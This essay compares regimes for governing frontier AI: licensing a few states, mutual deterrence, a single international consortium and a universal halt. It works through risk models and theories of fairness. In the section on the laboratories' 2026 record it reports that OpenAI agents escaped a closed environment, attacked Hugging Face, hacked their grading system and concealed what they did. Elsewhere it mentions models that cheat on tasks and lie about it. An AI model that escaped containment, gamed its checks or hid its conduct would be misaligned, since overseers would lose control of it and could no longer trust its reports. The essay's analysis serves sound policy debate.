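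Threats do not work on terrorists, so the great powers would have to deny them access to dangerous AI. These powers would track AI chips, possibly with built-in location features, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to block malicious uses. States would otherwise compete freely, using AI in their factories and armies, and would continue to benefit from it. The result might be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while other AI development continues.

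The plan rejects both a moratorium and a monopoly. It argues that armies want the very abilities a moratorium would ban, and that a treaty without inspections or the threat of force would be ineffective. This objection is about enforcement, and it applies more to a voluntary halt than to one that states would back with the same threats of sabotage. The plan also predicts that China would attack an American crash programme before it finished. It says only that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium.

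This reasoning is a problem for Amodei, who wants an American lead "as large as possible". If superpowers will not tolerate a large disadvantage in AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim, such a lead invites the sabotage they describe. Bauschard fears a worse response, in which China might move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, before the American advantage becomes permanent. A defender of exclusive rights cannot consistently argue both that a big lead keeps the peace and that a rough balance does.

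In this standoff, the threat of sabotage deters a state from pulling ahead, because that would alarm its rivals. But two powers that advance side by side may never alarm each other enough to strike, and both could build systems that neither can control. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves believe that if AI took over AI research at full speed, people would probably lose control even with the best present safeguards. They also warn that competition could lead officials to accept a risk above ten per cent, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton, before the first atomic test, set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Deterrence would lower the risk only if each side treated the other's gradual progress as a threat, which would create more occasions for sabotage and war.

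### One project for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues extend the argument that fewer builders means less racing, and propose allowing only one. Developers who compete will choose whatever design is most capable, and safer designs usually give up some capability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. A builder with no competitors can accept that loss, which is why the proposal bans everyone else from building. *Taking control* (2023), a later version of the proposal, relies on a global cap on training compute so that the project can do its research without being drawn into a race.

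The consortium would begin with models about as capable as the best available, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to reproduce their abilities in a form it could prove safe. It would make the models more capable only after that, and slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little evidence yet that such designs are possible. They also warn that a method for getting more ability out of a small model could make a large one far more powerful if the method leaked. Staff would therefore vet the research before sharing it, even with member states.

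Part of the reason for letting anyone build is that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, but one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many working in different ways. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though that would be harder to keep secure than a single one.

No national lead is at stake here, and a hostile state could not build first if the ban held. Even without competition, the builder's restraint would matter, because its scientists would want their work to succeed and its member governments would be waiting for the economic gains. Somebody would have to tell them if the next model was not safe enough. *Taking control* gives that judgment to world leaders and AI experts, but the leaders would have promised their voters those gains.

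Of the three plans, this one requires the most from the states now leading in AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues suppose that the United States and a few others might start by banning large training runs at home, which would shut down the leading American programmes before anyone else's. They leave open whether that is politically possible.

### What the excluded states would get

Amodei offers China cooperation on safety. Kumari describes a range of possible agreements, from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to joint standards and perhaps a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei wants any agreement to be either verifiable or so narrow that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. None of this would give China the chips. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest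 list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That could be true if Washington were willing to bargain away some of the lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. A lead that the United States intends to keep permanently would therefore give it little leverage.

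Countries that aren't competing to build frontier AI get less attention. They would benefit from new medicines and could buy AI services, presumably on the seller's terms. Kumari warns that as chips and models become tied to alliances, these countries may have to live with systems and rules made by others.

Small states would have even less assurance under the standoff, because neither power would make them any commitments. Its proponents count it as an advantage that deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, but small states could have used those negotiations to ask for something in return. While the standoff lasted, they would gain some protection from terrorists and from domination by a single power, but they would have no way to make either power more careful.

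The single project offers member states the most. Hausenloy and colleagues would give them a share of the proceeds and some influence over the direction of the work. They expect the first results to be scientific, such as new medicines, and point out that sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. Profits from AI that does ordinary jobs would be harder to divide. The proposal calls for a mechanism to divide them but includes no formula, and no remedy for a member that receives too little.

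They cite the trade agreement known as TRIPS as a precedent, crediting it with giving developing countries access to medicines. The precedent is discouraging, because TRIPS required its members to protect drug patents, and poorer countries had to fight for years before the 2001 Doha declaration confirmed that they could override those patents. Members of an AI consortium would be in a weaker position than those countries. They would give up the right to build on the first day but receive the benefits years later, if the project worked. By then they would have no programme of their own to fall back on.

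## Would stopping everyone be safer than letting a few continue?

The plans for letting a few states build all assume that the builders can control what they build. Advocates of a universal halt disagree, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its makers intend, and that one that escaped control would endanger people everywhere. A licence wouldn't give a builder that knowledge, so a licensed project would endanger everyone just as an unlicensed one would. An exclusive regime would therefore reduce the number of dangerous projects but not eliminate them. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, concludes that governments must prohibit superintelligence in every country, because it would threaten every nation whoever developed it.

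How much safer the world becomes with fewer projects depends on why projects fail. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the causes are independent, such as careless staff at one company and faulty code at another, ten projects together carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, and two carry about 10 per cent, so barring eight of the ten removes most of the danger. But if every project uses the same training methods, and those methods either work for superintelligence or don't, the projects succeed or fail together. The chance of catastrophe is then 5 per cent whether there are ten projects or two.

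Advocates of a halt mostly attribute the danger to the methods that all developers share. Scher and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour comes from an automated process that sets billions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Developers have not solved easier versions of the problem either. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it.

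Some people who work for the likely licence holders agree. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the field has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Alexandr Wang of Meta, who co-wrote the plan for mutual deterrence, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, though he believes a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Opinion in the wider field is divided. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, while most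 put it lower.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats the machine that turns on humanity as a science-fiction trope and argues that advanced AI is more likely to save people than to destroy them. If that is right, a halt would be a mistake, and safety would not justify barring most of the world from building a technology that isn't especially dangerous.

### Accidents, misuse, war and concentrated power

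Advocates of a halt fear loss of control more than any other accident. Letting only a few states build makes it less likely by reducing the number of builders, and perhaps by allowing those that remain to take more care. A halt reduces the risk further because nobody trains more capable models. Accidents with existing models could still happen, since people would keep running them.

The case for letting only a few states build is stronger when the danger is misuse, meaning that people deliberately use AI to do harm. A few guarded builders are less likely to leak a model than many unguarded ones, and they can refuse dangerous requests. But their customers may still try to misuse the models. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* mentions an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use its model, Claude, for research that could help build biological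 weapons.

A halt would keep such tools from improving, but it would also hold back defensive tools. Persuasion gives the example of an AI that could design both a deadly virus and a universal vaccine. Scher and colleagues reply that defenders may be too slow even where they would win in the end. An AI that can attack power grids, for instance, may exist for some time before anyone has used AI to secure them all.

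A single international project would largely remove the danger of war between the builders. Two or three national projects would not, because each government would fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to undermine deterrence could tempt states to strike first. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, adds that governments in an arms race could lose control of their own military systems. A halt would remove the military advantage they were racing to gain. It could still cause a war if other states attacked a violator's data centres, which the draft treaty would allow as a last resort. An exclusive regime would need a similar threat against the states it barred from building.

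An exclusive regime could concentrate power more than an open race would, because it protects the builders from competition. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Licensing a few builders would not necessarily increase that number, though a consortium would make its builders answer to member governments. Under a halt, nobody would get that power, but governments would gain smaller powers over data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers.

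### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the idea that fewer builders means less danger. It models a race among teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

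Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

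s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

Teams take full precautions, the maximum safety level of 1, if μ is at least e × n, where μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with each team that joins and falls if enmity falls or skill comes to matter more.

The table applies the formulas to a harsh case in which enmity is total (e = 1) and a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as from having the greatest possible skill (μ = 1).

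| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everybody knows everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this case, merging the last two teams reduces the danger more than removing the other eight. That favours a single consortium over two great powers keeping separate projects. The last column also counts against having two powers inspect each other's laboratories, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. But the model leaves out the possibility that inspectors could report corner-cutting and someone could punish it.

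Even in the model, a race with fewer teams is sometimes more dangerous. If each team knows only its own skill, only the less skilled teams take risks, and they rarely win when many teams compete. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and just over 1 per cent for five. Adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and the risk is then small.

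Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team taking full precautions never causes a disaster, an assumption no advocate of a halt would accept. A lone team has no reason to skip any precautions, so in the model a monopoly is perfectly safe and a halt would be pointless.

Suppose instead that even full precautions leave a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams make the same choices as before, because the extra danger shrinks their possible gains and losses in the same proportion. But with two teams and no information, the chance of disaster is now 65 per cent, and with one team it is 30 per cent. To reduce it below 30 per cent, the lone team would have to wait until it knew how to build more safely.

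### How reliable would a halt have to be?

Waiting helps only if nobody else builds in the meantime, so the safer choice depends on how likely the halt is to hold.

Let E be the chance of catastrophe under an exclusive regime. Let H be the chance under a halt that holds, and B the chance under a halt that breaks, where B is higher than both E and H. If the halt holds with probability p, its overall chance of catastrophe is p × H + (1 − p) × B. The halt is safer if this is lower than E:

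p × H + (1 − p) × B < E

Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

p > (B − E)/(B − H)

The figures below are invented.

| Exclusive regime (E) | Halt that holds (H) | Halt that breaks (B) | The halt is safer if its chance of holding exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 20% | about 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 40% | about 77% |
| 18% | 1% | 20% | about 11% |
| 2% | 1% | 20% | about 95% |

With the first set of figures, a halt has to be slightly more likely than not to hold to be the safer choice. If a broken halt is twice as dangerous, as in the second row, the halt has to be much more reliable. The third row roughly matches the view of many advocates of a halt, who think licensed builders would be nearly as dangerous as a race. On that view, even a halt that will probably fail is worth trying. Someone who trusts the licensed builders, as in the last row, would need to be nearly certain that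 a halt would hold before preferring it.

People who agree on how well inspections would work can therefore still disagree about a halt if they differ on E. The condition also covers only danger, not the benefits that a halt would delay.

Both regimes can fail, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. A barred state might build in secret under either one, and under the exclusive regime a licensed state might also drop its precautions. Inspectors would have to watch the barred states in much the same way in both cases. Counting cheating under the halt while assuming that everybody obeys the exclusive regime makes the halt look worse than it is.

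### The laboratories' record in 2026

Some evidence about E comes from the companies that would probably hold the licences. According to Martin, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. Amodei writes that they tried to hack the system that graded their work and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Common Dreams reported that the attack went on for days and that nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other hacking incidents.

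OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced AI developers in the world, and it failed to contain its own agents or to notice that they had escaped. This counts against the idea that licensed developers would handle frontier AI safely. It would be hard to exclude OpenAI from a regime that licensed the leading American companies, and excluding it would not help much, given the milder incidents at other companies.

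The incidents do not show that a superintelligence would try to take over, or that nobody can learn to control one. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. The incidents also provide no comparison with developers in the states that an exclusive regime would bar, who might have had worse accidents or kept them secret. A list of incidents is not enough to work out how often agents misbehave. OpenAI was also competing with several other companies when it lost control of its agents, so a licensed builder with fewer rivals might have been more careful.

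If the same companies would be racing after a halt broke down, the incidents are a reason to raise B as well as E. Suppose they add five percentage points to both E and B in the first row of the table, making E 15 per cent and B 25 per cent. The halt would then need a 42 per cent chance of holding, down from 53 per cent. If they added five points to E alone, the halt would need only a 26 per cent chance. So the incidents strengthen the case for a halt, but by less than if they were evidence against licensed builders only.

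### Would careful leaders be enough?

Amodei thinks that E could be "very small" if the builders take enough care, and he expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But he wants the law to require that care, Diario TI reported, because a single company that neglected it could endanger the public. Likewise, if an exclusive regime licensed three governments, one that neglected safety could endanger the citizens of the other two and of every country barred from building.

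Competition also limits how careful the leaders can be. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. A single international project could remove this pressure as effectively as a halt could. Two or three national projects would still face it unless they also agreed on how fast to build.

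In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that careful builders can reduce the risk, but thinks that making it very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has modelled how much time Amodei's measures would gain. The estimates below are medians, and those for waiting periods assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

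| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model does even less. The group's model-based estimate is that it postpones dangerous abilities by two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, but only large errors would turn a few months into the many years that he considers necessary. Amodei has said that the 14 days may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The newspaper also reported that METR, a nonprofit that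 evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison supports a halt if slowing down doesn't help anyone see further. Amodei expects that it would help, because the extra time would go into research on what happens inside the models. If that research succeeded, slowing down would be a reasonable way to locate the danger.

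A government might therefore want to let careful leaders continue for now and call a halt when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues object that the warning might come too late, and that a later halt would be harder to enforce because there would be more chips to find and perhaps secret government data centres.

Lifland would reverse that order, pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

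### Overhang and lost lessons

A halt could make the danger worse when it ended. Unused chips and ideas might pile up, creating an "overhang" that developers could then use all at once. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the first large training run after a five-year halt would get about 240 times as much out of each operation as the last one before it. People would face a sudden jump in ability instead of several smaller steps they could study and adapt to.

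The size of the overhang would depend on what the halt covered. The MIRI draft would slow the build-up of ideas but not of chips, while the hardwired pause would do more to limit chips. States that ended a halt deliberately could raise the training limit in steps, using up the overhang gradually.

An overhang is therefore most dangerous if the halt collapses and nobody controls what happens next. This risk is a reason to expect a higher B. In the table, raising B from 20 to 40 per cent raised the required chance of the halt holding from 53 to 77 per cent. The objection is serious, but it supports making the halt more durable at least as much as it supports having no halt.

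Critics also worry that a halt would deprive safety researchers of new models to learn from. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and most proposals for a halt would let researchers keep studying existing models. The objection is therefore weaker today, because those models should give researchers enough to study for years.

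A better version of the objection is that more capable models could do the safety research themselves. People might make less progress in ten years on their own than in two years with very capable AI assistants. A halt would rule out those assistants, and its limits on AI research could also slow some safety work directly.

Scher and colleagues doubt that the assistants would be both good enough and safe enough. The first assistants might be unable to solve the hardest problems quickly, and any that could might be too dangerous to build. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the assistants were trustworthy or under control. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake, and by then it would be too late to learn by building. Nobody has built such systems, so neither side can test its prediction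 yet.

The dispute affects the break-even condition because H has to include the risk after a halt ends. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent during the halt and 6 per cent when states start building again. H is then about 7 per cent, and with E at 10 per cent and B at 20 per cent, the halt needs a 77 per cent chance of holding to break even. If researchers learned nothing during the halt, and building afterwards was as dangerous as it would have been under the exclusive regime, the halt would only have postponed the danger, however well it held.

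## Is equal restraint fairer in principle?

A regime that lets only a few states build frontier AI could be as safe as a halt and still be unfair to the states it bars. People who call it unfair tend to conflate three complaints. The first is that it lacks reciprocity, because the builders demand a restraint they refuse to accept themselves. The second is that it imposes risk on people in the barred states, who neither chose the danger nor control it. The third is that it could lead to domination, since the builders might gain lasting power over everyone else. These complaints have different weaknesses, so it helps to test them separately.

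### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means that a state asks of others only what it will do itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeal to this idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* they write that "we advocate for treaties under which governments can't build superintelligence, either". They were answering a worry about governments and companies, so applying the line to small states' complaints against large ones is a reconstruction, though their treaty would bind every state. Among existing arms control treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons to all its members, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons.

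A halt and a free-for-all both give every state the same rights, so reciprocity alone doesn't favour a halt. It also permits some kinds of licensing. Most countries allow only surgeons to operate on people. This isn't generally seen as hypocritical, because anyone who qualifies may become a surgeon, and a surgeon who loses the qualification has to stop. An exclusive regime could work the same way if it licensed any state that met a published safety standard, and if the present leaders would stop when they failed it.

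This defence wouldn't work for a treaty that simply named the states that happened to be ahead in 2026. It's less clear whether it works for Amodei's preference for democracies. Being a democracy is a qualification of a sort, but it isn't a safety standard, and the government applying the test would be one of those it favoured. Formal reciprocity also doesn't account for the possibility that an identically worded ban burdens some states more than others.

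### Imposed risk

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the standard AI textbooks, calls it a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Russell was talking about companies, so applying his words to licensed states is again a reconstruction. But a licence from two governments would not mean that the people of the other 190 or so countries had consented.

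Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no, and Häggström points out that the driver, unlike the company head, at least asked the people he would put at risk.

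Consent is hard to apply on this scale, however. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that nobody could carry out a large project if everyone had a veto, so the consent rule that doctors follow with patients does not carry over. He wants democratic consent instead, and suggests that builders should obtain the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The United States and China together have little more than a fifth of the world's people, so even unanimous support in both countries would fall far short. A consortium that most governments had joined might meet the standard if they joined freely, but a government's consent means less if it joins to avoid losing its supply of chips.

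Most people in the building states would not have agreed to the risk either. An American and a Kenyan who both fear AI are in equal danger, but the American can vote for a government that would tighten the rules. The complaint specific to people in the excluded states is therefore more about their lack of control than about the danger.

Even with consent, an exclusive regime would need a limit on the total risk of extinction and some way of dividing it among the builders. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest such risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2 per cent per release, the chance of extinction passes one half after 35 releases, which two builders each releasing a model every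 six months would reach in under nine years.

A halt would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who might gladly accept the risks of AI for a chance at a cure. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes policies that "impose massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for speculative benefits in the far future. Whether a halt would impose harm in this sense depends on whether failing to invent a cure harms the people who need it. Most people think creating a danger is worse than leaving one in place, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the builders.

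*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also concludes that builders must show the risks to be manageable, on the unusual ground that nobody knows whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. It adds that this requirement does not entail a prohibition. In practice the two may be close, because if no builder can yet meet the requirement, none may build.

### Domination

The complaint about imposed risk is about AI going wrong, but excluded states may also worry about being dominated if it goes right and the builders keep control. Some political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, say that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's affairs at will, whether or not it ever does, so even a kind master dominates a slave. On this view, the excluded states would have a complaint even if the builders shared their medicines generously, because the builders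 could stop whenever they chose.

This too is a reconstruction when applied to an AI treaty, but many people expect AI to bring such power. Bove quotes Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Hendrycks and colleagues build their theory of deterrence on a similar premise. A technological lead usually fades as others copy the leader. An exclusive regime would forbid the copying, and AI that sped up research could widen the gap every year. As the builders came to need other countries' workers and engineers less, those countries would also have less to bargain with.

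A halt would not make states equal, because the United States and China would keep their armies and their existing models, and somebody would have to enforce the ban. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that strict worldwide enforcement might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already regulate a great many things, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They think a ban could leave ordinary people alone, provided it comes before better chips and algorithms make frontier training possible on a laptop.

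Officials could abuse the power to enforce a halt, but that power would still be far smaller than the power that comes with sole control of superintelligence. The objection that the states allowed to build could dominate the rest is strongest against two or three national projects, and weaker against a consortium in which the states that don't build have votes and can stop the work.

### The difference principle

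A defender of exclusive rights can accept much of this and still reply that the excluded states would be better off. The American philosopher John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed the difference principle as a test for such replies. It allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains why Rawls allowed them. People work harder when they can keep more of what they make, so a society with unequal shares will be richer, and its poorest members may end up with more than an equal share of a smaller total.

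Rawls started from an imagined equal distribution and asked whether each departure from it helped the worst-off. For the right to build frontier AI, a halt is the natural equal distribution, because nobody has the right. An uncontrolled race is also formally equal, because every state is allowed to build, but only a few could. Under his principle, an unequal system must also leave the worst-off better off than any other feasible system would, not just better off than they would be under equality.

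The scores below are invented, and stand for how well people live.

| Arrangement | Builders | Excluded states | Does it pass against the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal halt | 5 | 5 | |
| Exclusive regime that keeps most of the gains | 9 | 4 | No |
| Exclusive regime that shares the gains | 9 | 6 | Yes |

The regime in which the builders keep most of the gains fails even though it produces a higher total than the halt, because the builders' gains don't make up for the excluded states' loss. The regime in which the builders share the gains passes when compared with the halt, but it would fail if a consortium could deliver, say, 8 and 7.

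These scores don't account for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce everyone's score to 0 and the halt carries no risk. The sharing regime then has the following expected scores.

| Chance of catastrophe | Builders | Excluded states |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3 |

If the chance of catastrophe, c, is 20 per cent, the regime that passed earlier now fails. The excluded states break even with the halt when 6 × (1 − c) = 5, which gives c = 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The builders have more to gain and break even at about 44 per cent. Between the two figures, building is worth the risk for the builders but not for the excluded states, and the builders decide. This is the most precise form of the imposed-risk complaint. It applies even if nobody is reckless, because the builders could estimate the risk honestly and still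 accept one that harms the people they excluded.

A halt would also carry some risk. If it had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, its score would drop to 4.5 and the excluded states' break-even point would rise to 25 per cent. The catastrophe could have a cause other than AI. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of human extinction or collapse only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

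Rawls would not have made this calculation, because his difference principle covers goods such as income, wealth and positions of power, and applies only once everyone has equal basic liberties and a fair chance at the best positions. By analogy, a regime that never let new states qualify as builders might fail the requirement of fair opportunity, whatever its benefits.

Rawls did not apply the difference principle between states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* describes how critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended it globally. They argued that people no more deserve the country they are born in than the class they are born into, so a theory that corrects for class should also correct for country. Their version compares individuals, and "excluded states" is only a rough stand-in for the world's poorest people. Switzerland is rich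 but would be excluded, and some of the poor live in China, which would probably be allowed to build.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls held that rich societies owe poor ones help in establishing decent institutions, but not a continuing share of their wealth. A reader who agrees with him can't use the table to condemn an exclusive regime. But Rawls also held that peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them. A ban that a few states imposed on the others would violate that principle, however much the others gained from it.

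### What equality would cost

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose some people can see and others are blind. Blinding the sighted would make everyone equal, so someone who thinks equality is good in itself has to say that this would be better in at least one way, even though it would help nobody. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. He set out an alternative, now known as prioritarianism, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

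Suppose the exclusive regime gave the builders a score of 9 and the excluded states a score of 5. A halt would lower the builders to 5 without helping the excluded states. The difference principle does not require a halt in this case, but an advocate who relied on reciprocity alone might have to support one. One answer is that the excluded states would not stay at 5, because they would lose security and influence as others became far more powerful. That may be true, but this answer relies on an argument about domination, and the advocate has to show that the loss outweighs whatever the builders would share.

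The greatest benefit a halt might take away is medical progress. Bostrom, a philosopher who spent years warning that AI could cause human extinction, now argues that most people alive today would benefit from developing superintelligence fairly soon. He compares building it to a heart patient's risky operation rather than to Russian roulette. Not building it is also dangerous, he writes, because about 170,000 people die every day.

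His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying each year at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building increases expected lifespan when

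(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. When life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the highest worthwhile risk at 33 per cent. Growth raises these limits, because a richer world could make each year better as well as adding more of them. If life became twice as good, the 33 per cent would become 67.

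A universal halt need not last forever, however, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant than the 97 per cent figure. They compare the deaths that occur during the wait with the improvement in safety. The delays below are for a case in which safety research cuts the risk by a tenth every year. The last column is for people who value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before.

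| Chance that building now kills everyone | Best delay | Best delay with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Without discounting, the best time to build in this model is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, whatever the initial risk. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die during that year and miss the benefits.

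That death rate is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant risk, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, which would be about 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. With the real rate in the same formula, building becomes worthwhile only once the risk falls to about 6 per cent, at least for the next few years, until today's population has aged. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay grows from eight months to several years. With this correction, Bostrom's method seems to support a fairly long halt at levels of risk that many researchers take seriously.

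Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers would learn most from testing the system itself. If a halt began now, they would spend it on slower kinds of safety research. The halt might also become permanent, and the harm from delay would then have no limit. He stresses that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

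### Who would get the medicine?

Bostrom also argues that concern for the worst-off counts against delay. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and cannot wait as long, so a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worst-off, should want superintelligence sooner than someone who counts everyone equally. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks it still exists. If he is right, a halt might be hardest on the people that advocates of fairness most want to protect.

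But his models assume that the treatments reach everyone. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more but leaves that question out of his paper, though it is the main question for an exclusive regime. If only some people in excluded states received the treatment, while everyone there shared the risk, the highest risk worth taking for them, compared with never building, would be as follows.

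| Share of excluded people who get the treatment | If it raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | If it raises life expectancy to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97% | 33% |
| Half | 94% | 20% |
| One in ten | 77% | 5% |
| One in a hundred | 25% | 0.5% |

By this calculation, if superintelligence brought 1,400 years of life, even a small chance of receiving the treatment would justify a large risk. If the medical gains were more modest, almost any risk would be too high for people with poor access to them. So the argument from delayed cures supports an exclusive regime only if the regime promises to share the cures and keeps that promise.

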